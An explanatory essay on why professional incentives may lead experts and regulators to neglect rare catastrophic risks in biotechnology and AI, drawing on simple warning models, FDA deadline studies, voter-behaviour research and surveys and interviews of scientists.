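# Institutional Capacity, Professional Incentives and Catastrophic Risk in Biotechnology and AI

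## What it means to neglect a catastrophic tail risk

A catastrophic tail risk is an event that is unlikely in any given year but would do very large harm if it happened. Examples include a reactor meltdown near a large city, the escape of a laboratory-made virus that spreads easily between people, and the use of an artificial intelligence (AI) system to plan the release of such a virus. Scientists, engineers, regulators and company staff make many of the decisions that raise or lower the odds of these events, and most of them will retire without seeing one. Economists, lawyers and risk researchers have argued for years that societies give rare disasters less care than they deserve. One version of the argument is that this happens because of how the professionals themselves are rewarded. Testing that claim requires defining its terms carefully, especially "neglect".

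In statistics, the tails of a distribution are its thin ends, where the extreme outcomes lie. The economist Weitzman explains that rare extreme events are relatively much more probable in a fat-tailed distribution than in a thin-tailed one. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, observe that catastrophic risks tend to be both rare and fat-tailed, so a catastrophe may be an extreme outlier when it does come. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, gives an example from share prices. The largest monthly rise in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, between 1871 and 2021 was 50.3%, compared with the roughly 16% expected under a normal distribution with the same mean and spread. Pandemics follow a similar pattern, in which the deadliest few killed far more people than the rest. The worst past event is therefore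 a poor guide to how bad a future one could be.

Definitions of catastrophic harm vary widely. Phillips-Robins reserves the term for threats that could kill at least tens of millions of people. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the largest AI developers, sets a far lower threshold of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An argument about incentives can use any of these thresholds, provided the loss far exceeds what the people responsible would ever have to pay.

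Much of this work is also dual-use, meaning that it can do both good and serious harm. The standard example from biology is gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or enhanced properties. An experiment that lets an animal virus infect a new host might help doctors prepare for an outbreak, but it might also help someone start one. Precaution in such a field means forgoing some knowledge and medicines, so a scientist who takes fewer precautions than a critic would like is not necessarily neglecting the risk.

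### Oversight bodies and what they need

An oversight body is any regulator, review board, funder or institute whose job is to check other people's risky work. A nuclear inspectorate is a familiar example. A United States Government (2026) policy on high-risk life sciences research calls for a single independent body to review proposed experiments that might make a pathogen more dangerous, before a federal agency funds them. An oversight body can fail even when everyone in it means well. Its institutional capacity is its combined information, expertise, legal authority, independence and resources.

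An overseer has to know about a problem before it can act on it. Under SB 53, developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Legislators had earlier dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to a bill analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The office therefore depends largely on what developers, their employees and the public choose or are required to tell it.

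Expertise is the ability to judge that information. If a reactor inspector cannot follow an operator's calculation of how fast a core heats up without cooling water, the inspector has to trust the operator's answer.

The limits of legal authority are easy to overlook. The American review body for pathogen experiments would make recommendations to federal funders. It could not halt a privately funded experiment, and the policy's drafters concede that stopping all dangerous pathogen research would take further legislation.

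Independence means having no stake in the research under review. The same policy requires universities and other research institutions to set up their own review panels, and bars anyone with a conflict of interest in the research from reviewing it. The panel still belongs to the institution that would receive the grant, which is a good reason to have an outside body as well.

The rest can be carried out only as far as resources allow. Each year, the outside body may audit up to 25% of researchers' declarations that their work falls outside the rules. How many it checks will depend on its staff and budget.

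### A disaster once in a thousand years

Suppose an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any given year and would kill 10 million people. Multiplying the two gives an expected toll of 10,000 deaths a year, meaning the average over a very long run of years. The actual toll is zero in almost every year and 10 million in the rare year when the event happens.

The chance that a single year passes without the event is 0.999. If the years are independent, the chance that a professional's 35-year career passes without it is 0.999 to the power 35, or about 0.966, so about 97% of such careers end without the disaster. If these careers ran one after another, a disaster would occur about once every 29 careers on average. The expected toll per career, averaged over those with and without a disaster, is 350,000 deaths.

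Unlike a neglected tail risk, a hazard that killed 10,000 people every year without fail would have an agency, a budget and specialists whose professional standing depended on reducing the death toll. *Underprotection of Unpredictable Statistical Lives Compared to Predictable Ones* (Lipsitch, Evans and Cotton‐Barratt, 2017) argues that societies usually do more to prevent deaths they can predict fairly accurately than when the same number are at stake in an improbable event, and that this difference has no ethical justification.

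Phillips-Robins defends multiplying probability by harm as a starting point but warns against resting a decision on that calculation alone. When the harm is enormous and the probability is little better than a guess, the product can outweigh every other consideration. He cites the suggestion by some scientists that a particle accelerator had a tiny chance of producing matter that would destroy the Earth. Multiplying that chance by a large enough loss might have justified banning accelerators. He therefore asks for a plausible case in words alongside the figures. The example above assumes the figure of 1 in 1,000, but in practice somebody has to argue for it.

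### Neglect and four things that resemble it

Neglecting a risk means giving it less attention or precaution than the evidence available at the time warranted. A person can do this by never asking about the risk, or by asking and then doing too little. Available evidence includes what a reasonable inquiry would have found, but not what people learned only afterwards.

"Warranted" is hard to apply without a standard for how much is enough. In its findings for SB 53, the California legislature refers to due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", and simple arithmetic can make that phrase more concrete. A measure that halved the risk in the example would avert 5,000 expected deaths a year. If it cost $1 billion a year, that would be $200,000 for each expected death averted. An official who would spend that much to prevent a road death needs a reason for refusing to spend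 it here. There may be a good reason, such as doubt about the estimate, but an official who refuses without a reason is neglecting the risk.

Ignorance can produce the same conduct. A microbiologist might alter a soil bacterium to survive drought, unaware that the same change could make a related pathogen hardier, because nothing in her training or reading had suggested it. The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) notes that many researchers may not fully recognise when their own work has dual-use potential. Education is the obvious remedy. But if her institution had sent her a warning about that exact change and she left it unread, her ignorance would itself be a result of neglect, because the evidence was available to her.

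Lacking the means to act on a risk is different from neglecting it. For example, an inspector may suspect that a reactor's backup pumps would fail in a flood and ask for a test, but the operator refuses and the law gives her no power to insist. She has not neglected the risk if she used the means she had, such as recording the refusal and reporting it to her superiors. A minister who read her report and saw no need to act may well have neglected the risk. Recchia and Belfield, two risk researchers at Cambridge, write that governments lack "the right incentives or skill sets" for most extreme risks, and that technical expertise tends to be found outside government. Incentives and skills are separate problems, because recruitment can supply missing skills, but a skilled department with the wrong incentives may still ignore a risk.

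A decision-maker who sees a risk clearly and accepts it has not neglected it. Phillips-Robins imagines a regulator deciding whether to approve a new heart drug that will most likely save thousands of lives over ten years, but with a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a serious long-term danger to millions of patients. Approving the drug is a considered decision if someone estimated the risk, compared the alternatives and can give reasons. Phillips-Robins notes that the Supreme Court has allowed agencies to round a small risk down to zero in some circumstances. By the same test, an agency that does this has accepted the risk only if it first worked out that the risk was too small to change the decision. A considered decision can still be bad, or unfair to the people who bear the danger, without being neglectful.

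Disagreement about probability is the hardest of the four to tell from neglect. Suppose two virologists study the same data on an experiment that could, at worst, kill 10 million people. One puts the yearly chance of that outcome at 1 in 1,000, or 10,000 expected deaths a year. The other puts it at 1 in 100,000, or 100 expected deaths a year, and asks for lighter containment, as her estimate implies she should. They can disagree this way without either acting in bad faith. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*, experts on each side of the gain-of-function debate appeal to the public's well-being.

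One test is whether the virologist would accept stricter containment if someone persuaded her of the higher figure. If she would not, her objection does not depend on the probability. If she would, she may still be partly at fault, because her estimate may have drifted towards the convenient answer. Lipsitch and colleagues describe "rational incentives" to treat unpredictable risks as less probable than they are, and add that common statistical approaches also tend to underestimate low probabilities. The same low figure could therefore come from sound judgement, an honest mistake or self-interest. Comparing it with the estimates of equally informed people who have nothing to gain from the work helps somewhat, if such people exist.

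### Why the outcome does not settle the matter

A disaster does not by itself prove that anyone neglected the risk. Suppose the precautions the evidence warranted would have cut the yearly chance of disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Disasters would still happen under faultless care, but half as often as under neglect. If an observer initially thought neglect and proper care equally likely, and then learned only that a disaster had occurred, they should put the odds of neglect at two to one. Those odds justify an investigation but are far too low for a finding of neglect. Condemning the decision on the result alone is outcome bias, the error of judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known at the time.

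Years without a disaster are weak evidence that a field is taking adequate precautions. If the true yearly chance of a disaster is 1 in 1,000, a 35-year career has about a 97% chance of passing without one. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 99.7%, so it is almost impossible to tell the two risks apart from the experience of one career. Even at 1 in 100, about 70% of careers would pass without a disaster. A field could therefore be ten times as dangerous as its members believe, and most of them would still retire without seeing a disaster, sincerely convinced that their precautions had worked. To establish neglect or rule it out, an investigator has to examine people's conduct: what they knew or could have found out, what precautions they could have taken, how burdensome those precautions would have been, and what reasons they gave at the time.

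### The neglect thesis

People may neglect rare disasters for reasons that have nothing to do with their jobs. Phillips-Robins lists several general explanations, among them the human tendency to ignore small probabilities and the reluctance of voters to reward politicians for preventing something decades away. Wiener (2016), in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, adds "mass numbing", the dulling of feeling in the face of very large losses. The neglect thesis is narrower. It is the claim that professional incentives cause experts and overseers to neglect catastrophic tail risks, and it rests on four premises:

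1. Employers, funders and colleagues reward professionals for what others can observe.
2. Rare disasters seldom occur within a career.
3. The professional bears much of the cost of precaution or warning, and little of the loss if disaster comes.
4. No institution corrects the difference.

The premise that professionals are rewarded for observable work is plausible, since papers, products and electricity are visible and an avoided accident is not. It would be much weaker if employers promoted people for reporting near misses, or if funders routinely paid for safety work that yields no publication. It would also matter less if precautions were as visible as papers, as when an auditor can inspect a written risk assessment, although a professional may then focus more on the document than on the danger.

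If the probability of a disaster is low enough, one will seldom occur during a professional's career. To dispute this, one would have to show that disasters are more frequent than people suppose, or that professionals learn from smaller accidents and from other people's. Lipsitch and colleagues point out that a risk one decision-maker cannot predict may be predictable across a whole society. If a thousand laboratories each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each year, at least one will have an accident in about 63% of years. When a field shares its accident reports, people can learn from them without having a disaster of their own. This kind of learning is least available for the largest events, and Wiener regards the inability to learn from experience as the strongest argument for acting in advance.

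The premise about costs and losses would weaken if people who slow a project down or raise an alarm keep their posts, grants and prospects, because they then lose little by being cautious. It would also weaken where the people who create the risk are liable for the harm. Lipsitch and colleagues classify the underprotection of unpredictable lives as a form of market failure and suggest compulsory liability insurance as a possible correction. Because premiums are due every year, even when nothing goes wrong, insurance could bring part of a remote loss into the current year's budget.

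The claim that no institution corrects the difference is the broadest of the four. A single effective overseer would refute it, but only for the work it oversees. This requires evidence that a body with adequate capacity found dangerous work and stopped or changed it against the wishes of the people doing it. The existence of a statute or charter is not enough evidence.

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion also requires that professionals act as their incentives suggest. Some do not, out of conscience, professional pride or fear for their own families. Wiener argues that experts worry more than the public about rare catastrophic risks, the reverse of the usual pattern with familiar dangers. This counts against any version of the thesis in which experts stop thinking about disaster. It counts less against a version about what experts do, since an expert can worry as much as she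 should and still leave the containment plan unchanged. She can also worry more than the public but less than the evidence warrants.

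## How professional rewards can discourage precaution

Governments often spend more to rescue one trapped miner than to install ventilation that would save several miners nobody can yet name. Ethicists describe this as favouring identified lives over statistical ones. Lipsitch and colleagues divide statistical lives further, into predictable ones, such as those that road accidents will take next year, and unpredictable ones, such as those that a laboratory-made pandemic could take. They argue that unpredictable lives get less protection because people underestimate small probabilities and have incentives to play risks down. They add that some of these pressures affect individuals and governments as well as markets.

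### Estimating risk from a run of safe years

If a type of laboratory has operated for *n* years without a serious accident, the simplest estimate of the yearly risk is the number of accidents divided by the number of years, which is zero whether *n* is 5 or 500.

If 1,000 separate fields each had a true yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 and 35 years of records, about 966 would have no accident on record, giving an estimated risk of zero. The other 34 or so would have at least one, giving an estimate of 2.9% or more, nearly thirty times too high. Almost all the estimates would be too low, even though their average would be correct.

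Analysts have better ways to estimate risk from a record of safe years. If the yearly risk is *p*, the chance of *n* safe years in a row is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. Analysts can then calculate the largest *p* that would still give such a record, say, a 5% chance of occurring. For long records, this is roughly 3/*n*. An older rule, from the mathematician Laplace, initially treats every value of *p* as equally likely and gives an estimate of 1/(*n* + 2).

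| Years without an accident | Accidents divided by years | Laplace's rule | Highest yearly risk that fits the record (5% standard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 8.3% | 25.9% |
| 35 | 0 | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| 100 | 0 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

By the 5% standard, ruling out a yearly risk above 1 in 1,000 would take nearly 3,000 safe years. Members of a field with 35 safe years could quote a yearly risk of zero, 2.7% or 8.2% without making an arithmetic error, and they may prefer the figure that lets them keep working.

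More detailed evidence does not always narrow the range of risk estimates. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, compares two estimates. Lipsitch and Inglesby used infection records from high-containment laboratories to estimate a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per laboratory-year of starting a pandemic. The virologist Fouchier later accounted for the special precautions in his work on H5N1 bird flu and estimated that an accident there would start a pandemic once every 33 billion years. Even the lower end of the first estimate is more than three million times higher. Part of the gap is justified, because Fouchier was describing one unusually well-protected project. But Lipsitch was a public critic of such experiments and Fouchier carried them out, so neither was disinterested.

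### A model of when to warn

A simple model shows why someone might keep quiet about a risk even after estimating it correctly. Suppose a professional believes a disaster will happen with probability *p* unless somebody takes precautions. If she warns and the disaster happens, she gains *g*, such as credit, promotion or influence. If she warns and nothing happens, she loses *b*, because colleagues remember the false alarm. If she stays silent, she neither gains nor loses anything. Her expected gain from warning is *pg* − (1 − *p*)*b*, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *b*/(*b* + *g*).

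For society, by contrast, a precaution that costs *c* and would prevent a loss of *L* is worth taking when *pL* is greater than *c*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *c*/*L*. This assumes that a warning leads to the precaution, that the precaution works, and that money is an adequate measure of the loss.

Suppose a false alarm hurts a professional as much as a correct warning helps her, and a $10 billion precaution would prevent a $1 trillion disaster. Society should then take the precaution if the risk of disaster is above 1%, but the professional will warn only if it is above 50%.

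If the risk is 10%, the expected loss is $100 billion, ten times the cost of preventing it. The professional knows this, but if she speaks up she has a 90% chance of looking foolish, and her own expected loss is 0.8*b*. The model predicts that she will say nothing about this or any other risk between 1% and 50%. She neglects the risk even though she understands it and reasons correctly.

Her threshold does not depend on the size of the disaster. If the loss were $100 billion, society's threshold would be 10%, and the range in which she wrongly stays silent would run from 10% to 50%. If the loss were $10 trillion, that range would run from 0.1% to 50%. The range widens as the potential loss grows, unless *g* also grows or *b* shrinks.

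Much of *b* comes from outcome bias. A warning of a 10% risk is correct if the evidence supports 10%, whatever happens next, but colleagues who see only that nothing happened will count it as a mistake. A track record would help, but it takes too long to build. Someone who warns of ten independent risks, each correctly put at 10%, still has a 35% chance of seeing none of the disasters occur, and her record would then look the same as an alarmist's. If each risk is 1%, the chance is 90%.

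A warning that prevents a disaster can also remove the evidence that it was needed. Suppose there is a 20% chance that her employer will act on her warning and prevent the disaster, leaving no trace of what would have happened. People will then see that she was right only if the danger was real and her employer ignored her. With *b* equal to *g*, her threshold rises from 50% to 62.5%. If the chance that her employer will act is 50%, the threshold rises to 100%, and she never expects to gain by speaking. This problem is smaller where an inspection can confirm the danger, for example by finding a crack in a pipe before it bursts.

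### Changing the rewards, and the number of people who warn

The gap closes if correct warnings bring much larger rewards. With the same $10 billion precaution and $1 trillion loss, the professional's threshold matches society's when *g* is 99 times *b*. If *g* is nine times *b*, she warns once the probability reaches 10%, which is better than 50% but still means she withholds some worthwhile warnings. A penalty for false alarms is still useful, because if *b* were zero, she would have a reason to warn of anything with any chance of happening, and listeners could learn nothing from her warnings.

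For scientists, *b* may be unusually high. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, the philosopher Price worries that people who raise the possibility of a new catastrophic risk may face disapproval both for being doomsayers and for holding unconventional views. Serious candidates for such risks are likely to be novel and hard to study, so anyone who identifies one has to speculate. His example is cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can occur at around room temperature, which most physicists reject. If disapproval of unconventional views doubled *b*, the threshold would rise from 50% to 67%. Price gives no such figure, and measuring the penalty would require evidence about how experts treat one another.

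Conscience lowers a professional's threshold for giving a warning. Suppose she values giving an honest warning at *s*, whether or not anyone thanks her for it. Her threshold becomes (*b* − *s*)/(*b* + *g*). If *b* equals *g*, setting *s* at half of *b* lowers the threshold from 50% to 25%. To lower it to society's 1%, *s* would have to be 98% of *b*. A moderately conscientious person would therefore speak up more often than a purely selfish one, but would still stay silent about many risks that deserve a warning.

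Giving a warning as a group can be safer than giving it alone. If 99 colleagues sign a joint letter, split the blame for a false alarm evenly and can each claim full credit for a correct warning, each signatory's threshold falls from 50% to 1%. If they also split the credit evenly, the threshold stays at 50% because *b* and *g* shrink by the same proportion. But when one warning would be enough and the first person to speak takes all the blame, each colleague does better by waiting for someone else to speak.

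A large field will usually contain someone who speaks up anyway. Suppose 20 experts study the same hazard independently, and each has a 5% chance of arriving at an estimate above 50%. The chance that at least one of them warns is about 64%. Listeners have good reason to be wary of that person, who may have made the largest error. They may also take the silence of the other 19 as disagreement. But some of the 19 may put the risk at 20%, which would easily justify the precaution, and have kept quiet to protect their careers.

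### Priority, competition, short terms and costs to outsiders

A scientist may have to delay an experiment for six months to improve containment, and a rival could publish first in that time. Suppose the chance of this is 30% and being first is worth $1 million to her in salary and future grants, so the delay costs her $300,000 on average. If an accident would cost her $5 million personally, she delays only when the chance of one is above 6%. Her share of the loss does not grow with the number of people an escaped virus might kill. Weighing the research against its danger is also hard because, according to *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, the benefits are far harder to estimate than the accident risks. For the risks, analysts can set out the steps by which an accident would lead to a pandemic and estimate the probability of each.

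Competition can stop firms from taking precautions that all of them want. For example, two companies might be deciding whether to spend an extra year on safety tests. Testing reduces a company's own expected accident losses by $2 billion and costs each company $1 billion if both test. If only one tests, testing and lost customers cost it $4 billion in total, while its rival gains $3 billion. Each company gains $1 billion if both test, but each does better by skipping the tests whatever the other does. If its rival tests, a company that skips them makes $3 billion instead of $1 billion. If its rival doesn't, it breaks even instead of losing $2 billion. So neither tests, even though the managers of both may want to. A rule that binds both companies would solve the problem if it were enforced.

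Short terms of office make it less likely that an official's warning will be proved right while she is still in office. If a disaster has a 10% chance of happening over 35 years, with the same risk each year, it has about a 1.2% chance of happening in a four-year term. An official who cares only about her reputation while in office would therefore gain from giving a warning only if the credit for being proved right (*g*) were more than 80 times the blame if no disaster occurred during her term (*b*).

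Fox and Van Weelden (2015), in *Hoping for the best, unprepared for the worst*, reach a similar result for precautions that nobody else can observe. In their model, a policymaker wants to keep his job, and his employers judge his ability only from results. If a crisis is rare enough, he neglects to prepare for it, even when it could be catastrophic, and works instead on whatever will look good if it never comes. For example, a mayor might repair roads instead of flood barriers because voters will judge him on the roads in almost every term. The result depends on voters being unable to see what he did, so the problem would ease if they could inspect the barriers.

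Those who create a risk can also leave other people to bear most of the loss. Suppose that only a company worth $50 billion could prevent the $1 trillion disaster described earlier, and that doing so would cost $10 billion. Its shareholders can lose at most $50 billion, so on purely financial grounds the company should pay only if the risk is above 20%, although prevention is still worthwhile for society at any risk above 1%. Viscusi and Zeckhauser observe that bargaining, regulation and liability often work poorly for catastrophic risks because the losses are so rare and extreme. Compulsory liability insurance would also depend on insurers being able to estimate the risk.

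### The case that officials are too cautious

Many critics of drug regulation complain that regulators are too cautious, the opposite of what the incentives described above seem to predict. On this view, an official's safest course is to ask for another trial. She can expect hearings, lawsuits and photographs of the victims if she approves a drug that kills people, but very little if she delays one that would have saved as many lives, because the people who died without it rarely knew that it would have helped them.

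The model can accommodate this if silence is also penalized. Let *k* be the blame she suffers if she fails to act and harm follows. Her threshold for acting becomes *b*/(*b* + *g* + *k*). If *b* equals *g* and *k* is 98 times as large as either, the threshold falls to 1%, the same as society's in the running example. If *k* is 998 times as large, it falls to 0.1%, and she demands $10 billion precautions against risks whose expected cost is as low as $1 billion. Outcome bias also contributes, because people will condemn an approval after a disaster even if it was reasonable on the evidence, and officials who know this will refuse too much.

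A scientist who warns of a danger may also attract grants, invitations and a large audience long before anyone can tell whether she was right. In the model, these benefits have the same effect as conscience, because both reward the warning itself. If the benefits are worth as much as *b*, she gains by warning of any risk at all. The people best placed to receive them are probably those whose careers do not depend on the approval of the field they criticise, such as authors, campaigners and staff of institutes devoted to the risk. A field could therefore have too many public alarms even while the people running the experiments raise too few objections in private.

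These objections rule out any general claim that professional rewards favour risk-taking. They can be reconciled with the neglect thesis if officials guard against whichever error would become visible, and traceable to them, while they are still in office. Let *v* be the chance that a disaster, if it occurs, happens during an official's tenure and is traced to her decision. Her threshold for acting is then *b*/(*b* + *g* + *k*) divided by *v*. For a drug with rapid side effects, *v* might be close to 1, and with *k* at 98 times *b* she acts at 1%. For a rare disaster, the chance might be 10% that it happens during her tenure and 20% that anyone then traces it to her, so *v* is 2%. Her threshold rises to 50%, so she can be cautious about drugs but neglect catastrophes even when she would face the same blame for either.

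### Testing the reconciliation

This explanation could easily be stretched to fit any decision, because whichever error an official avoided could be called the more visible one afterwards. A fair test needs a case with evidence, apart from the official's behaviour, of which error people would notice.

Until 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, worked under no effective time limit. Congress then let it charge companies a fee for each review and, in return, set deadlines of six months for priority drugs and twelve months, later reduced to ten, for others. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) points out that anyone can see when an agency misses a deadline, while the damage a poor approval does to its reputation is uncertain and develops slowly, if at all. This difference suggests that officials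 would rush to meet the deadlines, with some loss of safety.

Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes a study by Carpenter, Avorn and Zucker of drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration reviewed between 1950 and 2004. From 1993 onwards, a drug was 2.7 times as likely to be approved in the two months before its deadline as in the two months after. Approvals had not bunched like this in the previous four decades. Drugs approved just before the deadline were three times more likely to be withdrawn from the market later, and two to seven times more likely to receive the most severe type of safety warning. Carpenter thought the main penalty for lateness was criticism from investors, financial analysts and patient groups. In a mathematical model he built with Grimmer, doubling the penalty for missing a deadline could increase the resulting error fourfold or more.

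The 2008 study provoked debate with FDA officials. An obvious alternative explanation is that difficult applications may take until the deadline, and the same drugs may have hidden dangers. The researchers found, however, that drugs approved just before the deadline were no more likely than others to be the first of their kind or to have needed an advisory review. Carpenter and colleagues later used more years of data and compared similar drugs, and again found more safety problems among those approved just before the deadline. Advisory committee records suggested that this happened because officials cut short their final deliberations and their work on warning doctors about risks. Nobody assigned drugs to approval dates at random, so the cause is less certain than the pattern. The deadlines may also have done more good than harm overall, by bringing useful medicines to patients sooner.

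*Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) models a regulator who wants to do a good job but also cares about her reputation. She must decide whether an electricity company's costs have fallen enough to justify a review of its prices. The company knows whether they have, and it can publicise her mistake if she orders an unjustified review but keep quiet if she fails to order a justified one. Less able regulators respond by ordering too few reviews, so the public sees fewer mistakes but customers pay more.

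Leaver compared this account with regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. If companies were buying influence, regulators with longer terms should open fewer reviews when costs were falling, because a company could bribe the same person for longer. If regulators feared criticism, longer terms should lead to more reviews. Data from American state commissions favoured the second prediction. Compared with a five-year term, a six-year term was associated with a yearly chance of review about six percentage points higher, averaged across companies, and with household bills roughly $20 a year lower. This supports the idea that officials avoid errors that will be publicised, and it suggests that short terms can make them more timid. It is weaker evidence about catastrophes, because electricity companies' costs change often enough for regulators to learn from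 experience.

A board that reviews dangerous pathogen experiments is more like Leaver's regulator than like an official blamed for a harmful drug. If it refuses an experiment, the applicants know at once and can complain, but if it approves one that is too dangerous, there will probably be no accident while its members are serving. The reconciliation predicts that the board will be lenient in ordinary years and strict for a while after an accident, when people are still asking who allowed it.

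Elected politicians decide how much money such bodies receive, and voters may not reward them for spending on prevention. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) shows how this could happen even if voters are fully rational. In its model, voters cannot be sure of a politician's motives. They might suspect, for instance, that a large flood-defence budget was really a favour to a contractor. They therefore re-elect incumbents who they know spend too little on preventing disasters, and would punish one who spent more. Healy and Malhotra (2009) found that spending on disaster relief won votes in American elections but spending on prevention did not, although they estimated that a dollar of prevention saved about fifteen dollars in damage.

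Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute that voters are to blame for the neglect of prevention. In two large national surveys, most Americans favoured more spending on prevention even when it meant higher taxes or cuts elsewhere, and they rewarded hypothetical candidates more for prevention than for relief. Respondents did not have to pay the taxes they supported, but ballot measures on disaster prevention were also just as likely to pass as other measures. The surveys concerned weather and disease, which people know well, so support for precautions against an unfamiliar technology could be lower. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters hear about relief because it follows a newsworthy disaster, but seldom hear about prevention. They cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief. A legislator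 who believes this has little reason to publicise a flood barrier she funded, so her voters are unlikely to credit her for it.

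## What studies of experts show about warning and silence

According to the warning model, an expert who considers a disaster 5% likely will usually keep quiet for fear of looking wrong. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies, with 5,342 participants, that looked for this reluctance.

### Warning in public and anonymously

In one study, 397 Americans imagined that they were experts on biological risks who saw a 5% chance of a dangerous virus emerging within three years. If it emerged, the virus would kill millions of people without a vaccine. Participants could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. The researchers told half of them that their names would be public and the other half that they would stay anonymous. On a 7-point scale, willingness to warn averaged 4.56 in the public group and 5.25 in the anonymous group.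 Worry about blame averaged 4.12 in the public group and 2.90 in the anonymous group.

Anonymity removes both the credit for a correct warning and the blame for a false one. If people had cared mainly about the credit, the anonymous group would have been less willing to warn. It was more willing, which supports the model's claim that blame weighs more when a risk is unlikely. But both averages were above the midpoint of the scale, so participants leaned towards warning even in public, whereas the model predicts silence at 5% without conscience and with equal blame and credit. The difference between the groups was also modest, at about 12% of the scale's range.

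In another study, 539 Americans imagined warning of a storm. For some, the storm had a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, and for the rest it had a 99% chance of killing one million, so the expected death tolls were almost equal. Those with the unlikely storm were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to stay anonymous (3.67 against 3.24). Chinese participants were more willing than Americans to pay for anonymity in both cases. The unlikely storm was also a hundred times deadlier, so people may have wanted anonymity because the claim sounded extreme, and not only because it would probably turn out wrong.

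Professionals gave similar answers. Caviola and colleagues asked 498 elected local officials in the United States to imagine writing a newspaper article about a threat to their town's revenue. The officials favoured anonymity more for a 1% chance of losing $100 million than for a 99% chance of losing $1 million. Their average ratings were 3.87 and 4.14 on a 5-point scale, where a higher number evidently meant a stronger preference for signing, so they seem to have been fairly willing to sign either article. In a separate study, 500 AI researchers worried more about being criticised for warning about an unlikely, severe risk than about a likely, moderate one (3.56 against 2.96), although the scenario described both as equally important to prepare for.

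People were much more willing to warn if others had already done so. In a simulation, this was enough to start a cascade. The person with the highest estimate of the risk or the least concern about criticism spoke first, which made it easier for the next person to speak. Objective evidence also helped, presumably because nobody is blamed for pointing out a danger that everyone can see.

The fear of blame has some basis. Participants, including judges and lawyers, thought a warning less justified if the danger never materialised. But when a warning proved mistaken, they trusted the person who gave it more, and blamed her less, if she had said from the start that the danger was unlikely but worth addressing. Any expert can easily say this, whereas objective evidence may not exist.

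All of these situations were imagined, and no participant risked a job or a grant. More people might stay silent if the penalties were real, or more might speak if they had a real duty to the public. The officials and AI researchers also answered questions about anonymity and criticism, but their answers are weaker evidence than a choice between warning and silence. The studies appeared as a working paper, and no other team seems to have published a replication.

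People may fear more blame than they would receive. According to *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, people overestimate how much being wrong in public damages their reputation. They also wrongly expect others to think less of them for admitting a mistake. That research grew out of disputes over findings that other teams could not reproduce. Such a mistake seldom does strangers much harm, whereas a false alarm about a pandemic might waste $10 billion, so the penalty for a false alarm could be harsher. Still, an exaggerated fear can keep someone quiet until she learns that it is exaggerated.

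Some blame for false alarms is rational. A reader replying to the essay *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* imagines a shepherd for whom a wolf is 100 times as bad as an alarm, while for his neighbours it is only 10 times as bad. The shepherd should call for help whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1%, but the neighbours should come only when it is above 10%. At 5%, he is right to call even though they are right to resent it. After enough false alarms they will stop coming, even when there is a wolf. The essay recommends scoring the predictions of both individuals and whole movements. A movement makes many more predictions than one person, so listeners could judge its reliability sooner.

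### What researchers and policymakers say about their own work

Nathan and Hyams (2022), in *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, interviewed 15 people working on advanced AI or on biotechnology, more than a third of them at the top of their fields. They grouped the responses into four themes: the engineering mindset, self-government, pure incentives, and norms and persuasion.

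The engineering mindset is a strong preference for finding out how things work and building them. One senior AI researcher said he would rather not think about policy because he found it boring and distressing. Someone like this can neglect a danger even when his career isn't under threat. Rewarding him for warnings would achieve little, because he isn't looking for anything to warn about.

Many interviewees described their colleagues as uninterested in governance and themselves as exceptions. Nathan and Hyams suggest that scientists may care more about policy than they admit to one another, or that the people who agreed to take part may be unusually interested in it. If scientists are hiding their concern, each may mistake the others' silence for indifference and stay silent too. An anonymous survey of an entire department could help show which explanation is right.

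Interviewees also tended to criticise neighbouring fields. One had watched the companies that make DNA to order develop safety norms, and was amazed to find none in protein design. An outside critic has less to fear from a field's members, who probably don't review her grants, but she also has less influence over their experiments.

An AI researcher said that self-government seemed to be the only kind of governance happening in his field. A biologist said the problem in biology was that nobody outside the field could be persuaded to govern it. This biologist had helped set up a voluntary consortium of DNA companies, despite opposition from people who argued that a company would bear no responsibility if it sold smallpox to a customer who released it.

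The interviewees' accounts of incentives are mixed evidence for the neglect thesis. Several said technical work pays best and draws the strongest problem-solvers away from policy, and one described a brain drain from Washington to California. But a senior microbiologist pointed out that scientists who break the rules lose their funding, and another interviewee thought selling the DNA for a lethal virus would ruin a company. These last two incentives favour precaution where a funder has already written a rule or where investigators could trace the harm to the seller, but they do less to prevent dangers that no rule covers.

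Nathan and Hyams include academic fashion under norms and persuasion. One interviewee wanted more research on predicting what a DNA sequence might do, which would help identify dangerous orders, but said that funders preferred "sexier" projects and that the work could be very dull. Several others described AI safety and AI research as separate communities, so the people studying the danger were often not the people building the systems.

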